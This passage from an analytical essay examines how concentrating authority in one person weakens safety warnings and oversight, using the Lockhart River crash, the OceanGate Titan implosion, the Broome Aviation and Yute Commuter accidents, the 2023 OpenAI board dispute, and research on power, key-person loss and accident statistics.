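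The ATSB found that two weaknesses at CASA had contributed to the accident: inspectors had too little guidance on judging an operator's management, and CASA neither made nor required proper risk assessments when operators wanted to expand. In the accompanying news release, ATSB (2007) said more cautiously that with more thorough guidance and risk assessment the accident "may not have occurred".

CASA did not accept this. In March 2007 it replied that it gave inspectors substantial guidance and recruited them for their experience and professional judgement. At the inquest later that year it argued that the investigators' 66% threshold was too low, and that their method was biased towards blaming organisations and encouraged speculative attempts to link CASA to the crash. It also claimed that the ATSB had a conflict of interest, because a pilot from the Papua New Guinea company had telephoned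 the bureau in 2002 with concerns about the chief pilot's management and the copilots Transair had trained.

Queensland's State Coroner rejected most of these objections in *Inquest into the Aircraft Crash at Lockhart River* (Barnes, 2007). He called the investigation thorough and competent, and found no bias or conflict of interest. The method, he explained, required investigators to consider organisational causes but let them drop any that the evidence did not support. But he shared some of CASA's unease about the 66% threshold, because he doubted that anyone could measure judgements about human behaviour so precisely and thought more serious findings should need stronger evidence. Barnes also wrote that he might not agree with all of the ATSB's conclusions, so his defence of its method does not by itself settle whether CASA contributed to the crash.

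CASA's files give each side some support. A manager there recognised the overload in a 1999 note without detailed guidance, so missing guidance cannot be the only reason CASA later let it continue. But the same note makes it hard for CASA to argue that the problem could not have been seen. The ATSB itself thought there was too little evidence to conclude that CASA would have found and corrected Transair's main problems if it had followed all its own procedures. One of the coroner's four recommendations is headed "Limit on multiple or conflicting roles".

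## How staff warnings fail when one person holds authority

Transair's pilots could take a complaint about the chief pilot only to him or to a safety manager who worked for him. Under that arrangement, a warning can fail at several points. Someone has to notice the fault and decide that speaking up is worth the risk. The warning then has to reach a person with the power to act, who must either fix the fault or explain why it can wait.

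If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time (an invented figure), about 41% of faults get a proper answer. Small companies should do well at the third step, because the person in charge is often in the same room. But if that person made the decision in question and also controls the reporter's job, the reporter risks losing the job by speaking up, and the boss has to judge his own decision. If speaking up and answering each succeed only 40% of the time, and the other two steps stay at 80%, about 10% of faults get a proper answer. The share may fall further over time, because colleagues see what happened to the last person who spoke up.

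### Stockton Rush and the hull alarm

OceanGate, a company in Everett, Washington, charged customers up to $250,000 each to visit the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023, Titan's carbon-fibre hull imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush. The fullest account is the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025).

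Rush was OceanGate's co-founder, chief executive, chief pilot, primary investor and board secretary. The company's safety manual provided for a director of safety, but investigators could not identify anyone who held the post. Several employees regarded Rush as the safety officer by default.

Rush also set the criteria for the hull alarm. Sensors listened for the sounds that carbon fibre makes under strain, and he decided what counted as a "hit". On the pilot's screen, a sensor's bar typically turned yellow at 30 to 50 hits and red above 50. Employees told investigators that the pilot had to abandon the dive on yellow, but investigators found no written rule, and OceanGate never abandoned a dive because of the system. Engineers wanted an audible alarm, but a former director of engineering said Rush was "totally against" it. The team on the support ship could not see the readings during a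 dive, so when Rush was the pilot, he alone watched for a warning.

In December 2018, Stockton Rush piloted Titan alone to 3,939 metres in the first of its two hulls, and the acoustic monitoring system recorded 153 events per sensor. If the company was already using its later thresholds and counting method, the bars on the display would have been far into the red. OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering.

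Rush had some expert support for relying on the system. An outside engineer wrote in June 2018 that it should detect an approaching failure early enough to prevent a catastrophe. A University of Washington engineer who had worked on the project disagreed. He told investigators that the data could show between dives whether the hull was wearing out, but that nobody had designed the system to predict a collapse during a dive. If he was right, a useful warning depended on someone studying the data between dives and being able to stop the next one.

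OceanGate's safety manual gave the mission director the power to cancel a dive, but the mission director reported to Rush, who often overruled the decision. On a Titanic dive in July 2021, the mechanism for dropping ballast failed. The mission director repeatedly told the crew to release the whole weight tray and surface. Rush refused because OceanGate had no spare tray, and proposed that the crew wait on the seabed for up to 24 hours until the emergency weights fell off. The crew eventually dropped weights without losing the tray.

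OceanGate had known about this problem for years. Before a 2015 test dive with Rush as the pilot, an employee questioned whether the hatch was secure, but the mission director let Rush go ahead. In its near-miss report, the company attributed a "get it done" mentality to Rush's position and the presence of important guests.

### The director of marine operations

David Lochridge joined OceanGate in early 2016 as director of marine operations, with more than 25 years of subsea experience. His job included keeping crew and clients safe. He told investigators that Rush and the director of engineering largely sidelined him.

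In December 2017 he began inspecting Titan before the engineers handed it over to his department. His report of 18 January 2018 listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and he wanted no trials of the submersible until the company had dealt with them. The next day he argued for more tests of the hull in a two-hour meeting with the chief operating officer, the director of engineering, a human resources representative and Rush. Rush recorded the meeting, and the transcript is among the exhibits on the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page.

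Rush said that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his attention to detail and safety, but that his views were now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired him on 23 January, stating in the termination letter that he and Rush were at an impasse over the hull. Within about a month, Lochridge had noticed the faults, put them in writing and reached Rush, so the warning failed only when Rush, who had the power to act, rejected it.

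On 6 February he complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, under a law that protects seafarers who report safety problems. The complaint got no further than his report had:

- OSHA's investigator emailed the Coast Guard on 26 February, but wrote to an officer who no longer handled such cases. Forensic examiners later concluded that the officer never received the message.
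- OceanGate sued Lochridge in June, accusing him among other things of sharing confidential information with OSHA.
- The OSHA investigator had a large backlog and never began the investigation, although both sides had sent in evidence.
- Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December 2018. He said that he and his wife wanted the ordeal to be over.

The U.S. Coast Guard called this a missed opportunity and thought early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its Titanic plans. This is plausible but uncertain. Lochridge had inspected the first hull, not the one that imploded five years later, and he never contacted the Coast Guard himself. But he was right to ask for more testing, because the first hull cracked in 2019.

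### A refusal that worked

According to Lochridge, the director of engineering had often been hostile to his warnings. But when Rush asked the director in spring 2019 to approve Titan for that summer's expedition, he refused, because the hull seemed to be flexing too much and the monitoring system was indicating possible structural damage. Rush had to schedule more test dives instead. On 29 May, before one of these dives, a pilot shone a light behind the hull's lining and found a crack about four feet long.

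This warning worked for a while because Rush wanted the engineer's approval. Lochridge could only advise Rush to stop, but the engineer could delay the expedition by withholding that approval, so Rush had to respond to him.

But Rush could still remove him, and OceanGate fired him that July. According to the engineer, Rush told him over lunch that two directors thought he should have known the hull was compromised. Rush said that either he or the engineer had to go, and added, "It's not going to be me." Investigators had only the engineer's account of this conversation, and he had his own reputation to protect.

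By the 2023 season the post was vacant. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that Rush had left it empty so that nobody could block the expedition or take concerns to the board. Money may also explain the vacancy, since OceanGate was asking staff to go without pay for a time. The last director of engineering had chosen to leave because he thought the company was compromising safety too much. Whatever the reason for the vacancy, nobody in the company held a post whose approval Rush needed.

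### Why outside experts fared no better

Protecting staff from being fired would have solved only part of the problem, because Rush also dismissed warnings from people he couldn't fire. In 2018 more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging him to follow established industry practice. The Marine Technology Society, whose members had drafted the letter, did not formally send it, but Rush received a copy and phoned to complain. In April 2019 an experienced submersible owner went down in Titan and heard cracking noises like gunshots. He wrote to Rush that part of the hull was probably breaking down, and asked what would make Rush stop. Rush answered that he planned up to five more dives to collect data.

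Laboratory research on advice suggests one reason staff warnings fail. In a typical experiment, participants estimate a quantity, see somebody else's estimate and then give a final answer. Someone who starts at 100, sees 200 and settles on 130 has moved 30% of the way towards the advice.

*The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011), by Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison, Naomi Rothman and Jack Soll, reports four studies in which people with more power consistently took less advice, partly because they were more confident in their own judgement. In one study, professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how readily they took advice. In two others, the researchers changed how powerful participants were before giving them an advice task. In the final study, people with more power were also less accurate. Morrison, See and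 Caitlin Pan found in *An Approach-Inhibition Model of Employee Silence* (2015) that people who felt they had little power at work were more likely to keep concerns to themselves.

These findings are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a company. Power in a laboratory lasts for minutes and participants don't risk their careers, so experiments may understate how much employees keep quiet. They may also exaggerate how harmful it is to ignore advice, because an executive sometimes knows more than the adviser. Surveys of real workplaces avoid some of these problems, but they can't easily show whether power makes people ignore advice or whether confident people who ignore advice are more likely to reach the top.

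### What OceanGate's board knew

Under OceanGate's bylaws, the board directed the company's business, so it could in principle have ordered more tests or cancelled an expedition. In 2023 the board met regularly and had six members, including a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, a former astronaut who had piloted submersibles, and an electrical engineer. According to a former director of engineering, the electrical engineer had designed the hardware for the hull monitoring system, so the board member best able to judge a complaint about that system would have been judging his own work.

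Rush controlled most of what the board heard. The admiral, who still considered Rush a hero, told investigators that Rush seldom sought the directors' views and that he couldn't remember any of them opposing a plan. He also said he had repeatedly told Rush about his own lack of expertise in regulation, although the announcement of his appointment quoted him as hoping to provide it. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that the board served mainly as a figurehead that made the company look credible.

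The directors had some information about the hull's problems. When a scale model of the hull failed a pressure test in December 2015, Rush told the company's stakeholders in a letter, and a director flew the broken parts to the manufacturer. It is less clear whether the board knew that senior staff had objected. The Coast Guard's account of January 2018 doesn't mention anyone showing the board Lochridge's report. If two directors did say in 2019 that the engineer should have known about the hull, they probably had not heard that he had refused to approve it.

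### The last warnings

The second hull also showed signs of damage. On 15 July 2022, as Titan neared the surface after its 80th dive, passengers heard a loud bang. A contractor raised this and other concerns with an OceanGate manager, who told her she had a bad attitude and no "explorer mindset". The company sent her home before her contract ended.

The strain readings changed after that dive. OceanGate's staff plotted them against time, which hid the change. A plot against depth would have shown it much more clearly. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) lists this flawed analysis among the safety issues. *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (Fatimah, 2025) reports that the NTSB found OceanGate was unaware of the damage. The Coast Guard judged Rush more harshly, writing that he knew of anomalies in the data and of possible damage. Both may be right,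 since he could have known about the bang and the readings without understanding what they meant.

If so, the warning process had now failed at its first step, because OceanGate had lost the people most likely to recognise the danger, partly by firing some of those who spoke up.

### What the Coast Guard recommended

The Coast Guard's report contains 14 safety recommendations. One would require submersibles to meet a recognised outside body's standards if an American company builds, owns or operates them, or if they carry anyone other than their owner in US waters. Another would require operators to file dive and emergency plans with the Coast Guard before diving. A third is for the Coast Guard and OSHA to agree on how to share evidence and when the Coast Guard should step in during an OSHA investigation. OSHA now sends these complaints to a shared Coast Guard mailbox, which duty staff monitor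 full time.

None of the recommendations deals with company boards or one person holding several posts, although the investigators blamed both. They also thought a director of safety could have made incidents much less likely. This seems doubtful unless someone other than Rush had controlled the appointment, because he had already fired one safety-minded director and overruled the mission directors. An outside body that could refuse to certify Titan would have been harder for him to remove.

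### Ways around the manager

A channel to a regulator works only if someone there reads the reports, has time to investigate and can stop the operation while the facts are still in dispute. Lochridge's complaint met none of these conditions. Because it was also a complaint about his dismissal, it went to an agency that could judge whether OceanGate had treated him unfairly but had no particular expertise in hulls. Staff who report hazards need a separate way to get the technical evidence to engineers who can assess it. Legal protection from retaliation, which some AI laws also provide, helps only if it takes effect before legal costs make them give up.

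Confidentiality is much harder to protect in a company of ten. Perhaps two or three people know about a fault, and one may already have argued with the manager about it, so leaving the name off the report hides very little. An independent body can remove identifying details and combine reports from many companies, as NASA does for American aviation. This works well for a hazard that many operators share, such as a confusing approach chart. It would have done little for Titan, because any useful description of its hull would have identified the company.

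A regulator can better protect the source by making its response look routine. For example, it might inspect several operators in the same month and ask each for the records that would reveal the fault. Automatic reporting is probably safer still. If every inspection report had to go to an outside certifier as well as the chief executive, an employee in Lochridge's position wouldn't have to decide whether to go over his boss's head, and his boss couldn't easily punish him for the disclosure.

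The head of safety should meet a director privately on a regular schedule, such as every three months, so that one more conversation won't attract attention. The director must be independent of the manager and able to pay for an outside engineer's opinion. The board should also have to approve any dismissal of the head of safety, after hearing that person's side directly. Under that rule, OceanGate's directors would have heard from Lochridge before he lost his job.

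Many ten-person companies have no such director, because the owner is the only board member or has filled the board with friends. Their staff can raise warnings only with someone outside the company, and that person needs the power to stop the work.

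## What happens when the key person is absent or cannot be replaced

OceanGate's staff knew who could stop a dive, but he usually refused to. At other companies, when the person who can stop the work is on leave, in another town or flying an aeroplane, decisions either wait or fall to people without the authority to make them.

Dependency on one person also makes that person hard to discipline. An owner, board or regulator who wants to remove the only qualified manager may have to shut the business down to do it.

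### A stand-in with another job

Broome Aviation flew charters from Broome, in the north of Western Australia, with ten aircraft and seven seasonal pilots. In October 2022 it told the regulator, CASA, that its head of flying operations, the Australian title for a chief pilot, was stepping down for medical reasons. CASA rejected the first proposed replacement, who had never carried passengers or cargo commercially. The company then proposed a pilot who worked for another operator in the town and was free during that operator's off season.

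The ATSB's *Fuel starvation and forced landing involving Cessna 310R, VH-DAW* (2025) describes how CASA approved this second candidate. The inspector had recently assessed the same pilot for a deputy's post at the other company, and expected the Broome job to last a month. He therefore did not assess the candidate's experience with training and checking or with twin-engine aircraft, or whether the candidate could supervise Broome's pilots while working for two operators. However, emails showed that the inspector knew the regular head would be on leave until April.

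CASA gave its approval on 12 December. Nobody recorded the one-month limit or called Broome when the month was up. Broome had applied for a deputy, but CASA approved the stand-in as head, and the stand-in apparently did not learn this until a CASA visit the following June.

At the end of February, the regular head's return was postponed to late June. The stand-in was due back at the other operator, so the stand-in and Broome's chief executive agreed on a smaller job of training and checking pilots, confirming rosters and answering questions. From March to June, the stand-in recorded 458 hours of duty at the other operator and 33.85 hours at Broome, where the average was about two hours a week. The stand-in worked more hours at Broome than this, often dropping in after a day's flying without recording the time. The other operator had told the stand-in to stop working for Broome in March, and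 its managers did not know that the arrangement had continued.

Two senior pilots who might have filled the gap also left during the regular head's absence. Broome had relied on them to supervise flights in its Cessna 310, a twin-engine aeroplane. One had also been the safety officer. Broome did not replace that pilot, and safety meetings stopped.

### What the missing supervisor might have seen

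The Cessna 310 has two main fuel tanks and two auxiliary ones, and the pilot must switch between them in the right order. One of Broome's pilots believed the engines would falter if they ran on the auxiliary tanks for more than 45 minutes, so the pilot used them for only 40. The same pilot also planned flights as if there were no wind, because they didn't know how to enter it in the planning software.

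The stand-in had flown a Cessna 310 once before CASA's assessment, and had about 23 hours in the type before testing the pilot on 25 April 2023. The pilot had not flown the type for 130 days. The test flight lasted 2.4 hours and did not involve the auxiliary tanks. Afterwards, the pilot took questions about the aeroplane to someone who had left the company, because the stand-in knew so little about it.

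On 20 June the pilot flew a passenger from Broome to Turkey Creek, then headed back towards Derby to refuel. The plan did not leave enough fuel for the required reserves. On the way out, the pilot had probably forgotten to switch the right engine to its auxiliary tank, which drained the right main tank further than intended. Near Derby both engines began to surge. The ATSB estimated that the auxiliary tanks still held roughly 155 litres, but the pilot could not restore power and tried to land on a highway. A wing hit a tree. The pilot suffered serious facial injuries and the passenger minor ones.

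The ATSB listed the thin supervision and CASA's handling of the appointment among the contributing factors. That seems right, though the regular head might not have caught the mistake either. He or she left the checking of Cessna 310 pilots to the supervisory pilots, and said that nobody followed up a pilot's flying between yearly checks. The regular head did read monthly fuel reports and talk to pilots whose figures looked odd, but would hardly have noticed this aeroplane burning 124 litres an hour instead of the expected 120. The practice flights that the regular head expected new Cessna 310 pilots to make before their test offered a better chance of catching the mistake. A supervisor on a long practice flight would have seen the tanks change over at the wrong time.

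CASA had two opportunities to review the arrangement. In February an inspector noticed that a one-month appointment was in its third month. The inspector thought the plan to supervise "on a remote basis" was unorthodox, but assumed a colleague had already done a full assessment. The inspector visited on 14 June, six days before the accident, and accepted that the stand-in was providing some oversight, although Broome could not produce any record of the meetings. The final report did not include the inspector's doubts about the arrangement.

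CASA stands by its surveillance, saying that its inspectors examined the acting head's status, spoke to pilots about the pressure they had reported from management, and found no breach of the rules. This is hard to reconcile with the ATSB's account of the June visit, in which the inspector saw no reason to interview any pilots because "everyone seemed happy".

### Yute: four people with authority, none in the office

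Yute Commuter Service flew small aeroplanes from Bethel, Alaska, to villages, most of which have no road. Its pilots had to fly by sight because the aircraft were not certified for flight in cloud. On 6 February 2020, one of the aircraft hit snow-covered ground about half an hour after take-off, killing the pilot and all four passengers. The pilot had joined the company a month before and was on his fourth passenger flight.

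The owner, the director of operations, the chief pilot and a senior pilot could each exercise operational control, which included the power to cancel a flight. That morning the owner had operational control, from his home 360 miles away. AIN's *NTSB Cites Weather as Issue in Yute Alaska Crash* (2022) reports from the interviews that the director of operations was in Las Vegas and the chief pilot was out flying. The senior pilot was also scheduled to fly.

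Yute had four managers, but their absences overlapped. Two lived elsewhere for part of the year and the other two flew passengers, so when the first two were away, the office would have no manager in it on a normal flying day. If each of the four had been absent half the time, independently of the others, the office would have had no manager on only one day in 16.

Two employees ran the desk instead. AIN's *NTSB Says Lax Procedures and Company Oversight Resulted in 2020 Yute Crash* describes them as former customer service agents who had learned what they knew about aviation on the job. One of them could not correctly explain the special clearance the flight left under, which lets a pilot take off when visibility is below the usual minimum.

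The owner had discussed the forecast with the desk by telephone at about 7:30. The flight left more than three hours later, after the pilot had waited in the office for the weather to improve. Visibility was four miles at 10:30. At 10:43, around the time of take-off, it was one and a quarter miles, below the company's minimum of two, and two minutes later it was five. The weather was changing too quickly for an early call to settle whether to go. Someone on site needed to check conditions at 10:40 and have the authority to cancel the flight.

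Yute's manual did provide for this. The pilot had to fill in a risk form, and could not leave until the director of operations or a delegate approved it. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the crash records that nobody found a form for this flight, and that investigators could not determine who had approved it. Staff did not even agree on the weather limits:

| Who | Lowest cloud, in feet | Visibility, in miles |
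|---|---|---|
| Director of operations | 500 | 2 |
| Chief pilot, for new pilots | 1,000 | 2 |
| Flight coordinator | 500 | 3 |
| Flight follower | 1,000 | 2 |

The owner gave the same minimum as the director, but said about 1,000 feet and five miles would suit a new pilot better. The company had no procedure for passing such limits to the desk. The cloud that morning was at 600 feet, so the flight should not have left under two of the four answers, regardless of visibility.

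The NTSB blamed the pilot's decision to continue into poor visibility and named the company's weak operational control as a contributing factor, but it did not single out the managers' absence. A manager in the building might well have let the flight go, because the director of operations later called the conditions "a typical operation" and former pilots described pressure to fly in bad weather from managers who were present. I put more weight on the missing form and the four different answers than on the absence, because an absent manager can still control a flight if the staff know the weather limit and must telephone when conditions are near it.

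A very small company can lose its second opinion when one person is busy with other work. In April 2016 a charter aeroplane crashed near Angoon, Alaska, killing three people. Its pilot and the director of operations were partners and the company's only employees. The pilot had radioed that he was diverting over lower ground. The NTSB found that he had turned into the wrong valley, and that the director could not see this on the company's tracking system because he was also flying at the time.

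### Research on losing a leader

Accident reports cover companies where something went wrong, so they don't show what usually follows the loss of a key person. To learn that, economists have looked for cases where the reason for the loss had little to do with how the business was doing.

In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013), Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide followed Norwegian firms after the deaths of more than 500 founders and compared them with similar firms whose founders had lived. Sales fell by about 60% on average and employment by about 17%, and the damage lasted. However, a founder's death also changes who owns the firm and may bring debts and family disputes, so not all of the fall comes from losing a manager.

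A chief executive's hospital stay takes them away from the firm without changing who owns it. *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, linked Danish firms to their chief executives' hospital records and found that profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital. Stays by other senior managers had no similar effect. The losses were larger in growing firms, family-controlled firms and industries that depend on skilled staff. Many small operators and AI firms fit this description.

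Software engineers measure this dependency with a project's "truck factor", the number of developers who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) before it stalled. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, Guilherme Avelino, Leonardo Passos, Andre Hora and colleagues (2016) used each file's history to identify its main authors, then removed the most prolific developers one by one until more than half the files had no author left. Of 133 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 65% had a truck factor of one or two. When the researchers asked the projects' developers about the results, 84% of usable answers agreed at least partly about who the main authors were, but only 53% agreed with the estimated truck factor. Some developers said, in effect, that others could pick up the work.

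Sometimes new people take over when the key people leave. *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (Avelino et al., 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects. In 315 of them, all the key developers had left, and 128 of those (41%) survived because new key developers took over.

All four studies measure business or project outcomes, not safety, and an absence that hurts the business can lower the risk of an accident. A single-pilot operator whose pilot is in hospital earns nothing, but it also can't have an accident. Broome and Yute were more dangerous because they kept flying. The research does support the idea that even a short absence by a leader matters, and that the next most senior person often can't make up for it.

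### When removal does not remove anyone

Yute also shows how hard it can be to replace a manager the regulator has judged inadequate. In May 2019 the FAA told the company that its chief pilot had failed in his duties and would lose the post in 30 days unless Yute gave good reasons against removing him. According to AIN, the FAA did not approve a successor until the end of September, and it is unclear who held the post over the summer. The former chief pilot stayed on as the senior pilot who could exercise operational control. In January 2020 he taught the ground school attended by the pilot who crashed.

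The best-known case of a board trying and failing to remove a leader is that of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in November 2023. A charity controlled the company, and the charity's board could dismiss the chief executive. Staff and investors had no vote, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. The six board members were the chief executive, Sam Altman; the company's president, Greg Brockman; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

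On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, and by Sunday night had replaced her with Emmett Shear, who came from outside the company. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

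By the following Wednesday Altman was on his way back. D'Angelo kept his seat, the other three directors who had voted for the dismissal lost theirs, and two new directors joined him. (OpenAI has rearranged its board again since.)

### Competing accounts of the dismissal

Sutskever gave his version under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. His 52-page memo for the outside directors accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati, and he had not checked some of the stories with the people involved. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, waiting until the board no longer had a majority friendly to Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the problem go away.

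Sutskever also testified that the process was rushed, that the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. That weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival. These details suggest that the board had no succession plan.

Toner publicly explained the dismissal in 2024, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Like Sutskever, she said the directors had kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to undermine them.

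OpenAI's new board had meanwhile commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the company's finances. The summary also said that the old board had acted within its powers but without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman said he should have handled a disagreement with one director with more grace. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't tell how the lawyers dealt with Toner's specific claims. The new directors who commissioned the review also owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back.

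These accounts disagree about whether Altman deserved to go, but they largely agree about why he returned. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep the company together after it did. It is less certain that he was irreplaceable, because nobody found out whether 700 people would have left or whether OpenAI could have recovered if they had. Many employees were loyal to him, but they also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board had told them almost nothing, so they had little reason to side with it over a boss they knew. The same board might have won if it had had evidence it was willing to share and a successor who wanted the job.

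### Deputies, procedures and planned absences

A useful deputy can make the manager's decisions without asking permission. In an air operator, that means being able to cancel a flight, ground an aircraft, change the roster and pay for stranded passengers to stay overnight. The deputy also needs enough time to do the job. Broome's stand-in had the title and, as far as CASA was concerned, the full authority of the post, but only a couple of recorded hours a week to use it.

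Broome's manual already contained some of the safeguards the operator lacked in practice. It required a handover form and a specified period for any deputy's appointment, and it barred the deputy from acting as head of flying operations for another company at the same time. CASA warned in its guidance that a person with duties at several operators was unlikely to have the capacity for the post. Regulators also limit how long some posts may stay vacant or who may fill them, but a rule about vacancies has little effect when someone formally holds the post but almost nobody is doing the work.

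Broome now has a full-time head of flying operations and a deputy. The ATSB (2025) has closed the supervision issue as adequately addressed, citing a new training and checking system and a head who is actively involved in supervision. But the deputy is also the safety manager, so whenever the head is away, the person who ought to question decisions about flying will be making them. A senior pilot would be a better deputy if Broome can spare one.

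Written procedures matter most for decisions that can't wait. Yute needed one page on the wall listing the weather limits for each pilot, the people who could release a flight, and an instruction to keep the aeroplane on the ground if none of them could be reached by telephone. That instruction is the most important item because, without it, a desk clerk who can't reach a manager has to either guess whether the flight is safe to release or hold it and annoy the passengers.

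An operator can find out whether these arrangements work only by having the manager go away. Banks have done something similar for decades. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an American bank regulator, advises them to make staff take two consecutive weeks off each year, mainly because a fraud that needs daily attention tends to surface when somebody else does the job. An operator could have the manager take two weeks' leave and answer the telephone only in an emergency, while the deputy notes every decision that had to wait, every decision that somebody made without authority, and every password or supplier's number that nobody could find. The first test should be in a quiet month. A second in the busy season would be fairer, because the deputy would face more decisions that can't wait.

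Planned absences are less useful to a board that may have to dismiss its chief executive, although they let directors watch a possible successor at work. The directors would still have to ask the successor in advance about taking the job against the chief executive's wishes. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but three days after his dismissal she was asking for him back.

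## How strong the evidence on concentrated authority is

The Agnes Water, Lockhart River and Titan cases show how one person holding several posts can let errors through. They don't show how often this happens, because investigators wrote about these companies only after people had died. Finding out whether combining posts raises risk would require comparing accidents per flight hour at companies that combine them and at similar companies that don't. American figures on accidents and flight hours are not good enough for that comparison.

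### What a share of accidents leaves out

Suppose a country's charter companies fly a million hours and have 50 accidents, 30 of them at companies where the owner also runs flight operations. These owner-run companies have 60% of the accidents, but whether they are more dangerous than the others depends on how many of the million hours they fly.

| Owner-run companies' share of the flying | Their accidents per 100,000 hours | Other companies' accidents per 100,000 hours |
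|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 2.9 |
| 60% | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 10 |

The same 30 accidents could mean that owner-run companies are more than three times as dangerous as the others, equally dangerous or much safer, depending on how many hours each group operated. Counting companies instead of hours would not help, because companies differ so much in size.

Accident reports are also biased because investigators look for weaknesses in a company's management after a crash. Combined posts are so common among small operators that investigators will often find them, even if the combination did no harm. An inspector might find an equally overloaded manager at a company that has never had an accident, but nobody would write a similarly detailed report about it.

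### The NTSB's review of 576 accidents

The largest recent American source is the NTSB's 2024 review of its investigations of accidents on Part 135 flights from 2010 to 2022. There were 576 such accidents, 116 of them fatal. The NTSB looked for recurring weaknesses and based its recommendations on the accidents that showed them.

The NTSB found 12 accidents, with 45 deaths, in which the company had controlled the flight poorly or been slow to notice that it was missing. The companies ranged from a two-man partnership to an air ambulance firm with about 4,000 employees and 404 helicopters. Only two of the 12 appear to have had fewer than ten employees, although most Part 135 companies are that small. This doesn't show that small companies are safer, because they also fly less and the NTSB did not choose the 12 as a representative sample.

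The NTSB concluded from these cases that making a dispatcher and a captain jointly responsible for a flight would reduce the chance of one person's mistake causing an accident. This is an expert judgement, not a measured effect. The review mentions one comparison, in which the FAA found that police and air ambulance operators that required a pilot and a colleague to agree on each flight had significantly better safety records than comparable operators that did not. The NTSB gives no figures for the difference. Operators that choose to require agreement may also be better run in other ways, and the comparison concerns the decision to fly, not who holds the management posts.

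The evidence on safety management systems also rests mostly on judgement. FAA staff judged that such a system could have mitigated 35 serious accidents between 2015 and 2019, but they knew how each flight had ended and were arguing for a new rule. One accident the review cites involved combined posts. An air tour helicopter crashed in Hawaii in December 2019, killing seven people. Investigators found that the company's president, who was also its director of operations, wrongly believed the company was too small for a safety management system.

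The evidence for recording flight data and reviewing it regularly is more direct. After a cargo aeroplane crashed at Charleston, West Virginia, in 2017, investigators used air traffic control data and airport camera footage to reconstruct the crew's earlier landings. For three months, the two pilots had routinely broken company procedure on visual approaches. The company, which had 38 pilots and 12 bases, had no formal programme for detecting this. Recordings would have revealed the habit without anyone having to report a colleague. They would be useful at any company, but the crash doesn't show whether concentrated authority makes such habits more likely.

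### The missing accident rates

The NTSB had hoped to compare types of Part 135 operator, including those with only one captain, but its accident database and the FAA's figures on flying activity were inadequate for this. It identified five accidents that probably involved one-captain operators, less than 1% of the 576 accidents, although these operators make up about 30% of the companies. Given the limits of the data, this low share does not establish that one-captain operators are safer.

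But all five accidents were fatal, compared with a fifth of the whole sample. If the five were a random draw, the odds against this would be about 3,000 to 1. The reviewers had to work out the type of operator from the papers in each file, so they may well have missed less serious accidents. A fairer comparison is with the 116 fatal accidents, of which the five make up about 4%.

If each of the 550 or so one-captain operators has a single aircraft, together they have about 5% of the Part 135 fleet, and their fatal accident rate per aircraft is about average. But if those aircraft each fly half as many hours as the rest, their rate per hour is nearly double the average. With only five accidents, the true rate could easily be a third of the estimate or more than twice as high. These figures therefore don't show whether one-captain operators are safer or more dangerous than others.

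Better data on flying hours would help, but the figures conflict even for air ambulance helicopters, whose operators must report their hours. For 2022, the operators reported about 518,000 hours, while the FAA's voluntary survey produced an estimate of 680,000. The same 11 accidents give a rate of 2.1 per 100,000 hours using the first figure and 1.6 using the second.

Part 135 operators as a whole have higher accident rates than the airlines. They tend to be smaller, but they also fly to remote airstrips, pick up patients at night and follow looser rules, so the difference is weak evidence that safety depends on who holds which post.

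### Research on powerful chief executives

Research on large companies has the comparison groups that accident reports lack, but most of it measures financial performance. Dan Dalton, Catherine Daily, Alan Ellstrand and a colleague pooled 31 studies in *Meta-Analytic Reviews of Board Composition, Leadership Structure, and Financial Performance* (1998) and found little evidence of a systematic link between having the chief executive also chair the board and how well the company did financially.

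Studies of rule-breaking are closer to the subject. In *Causes and Consequences of Earnings Manipulation* (1996), Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney compared 92 companies that the American securities regulator had accused of accounting violations with similar companies it had not accused. The chief executives of the accused companies were more likely to chair the board and more likely to have founded the company. The accused companies were also less likely to have an audit committee, so it is hard to tell which feature mattered. The regulator may also have been more likely to catch some kinds of company than others.

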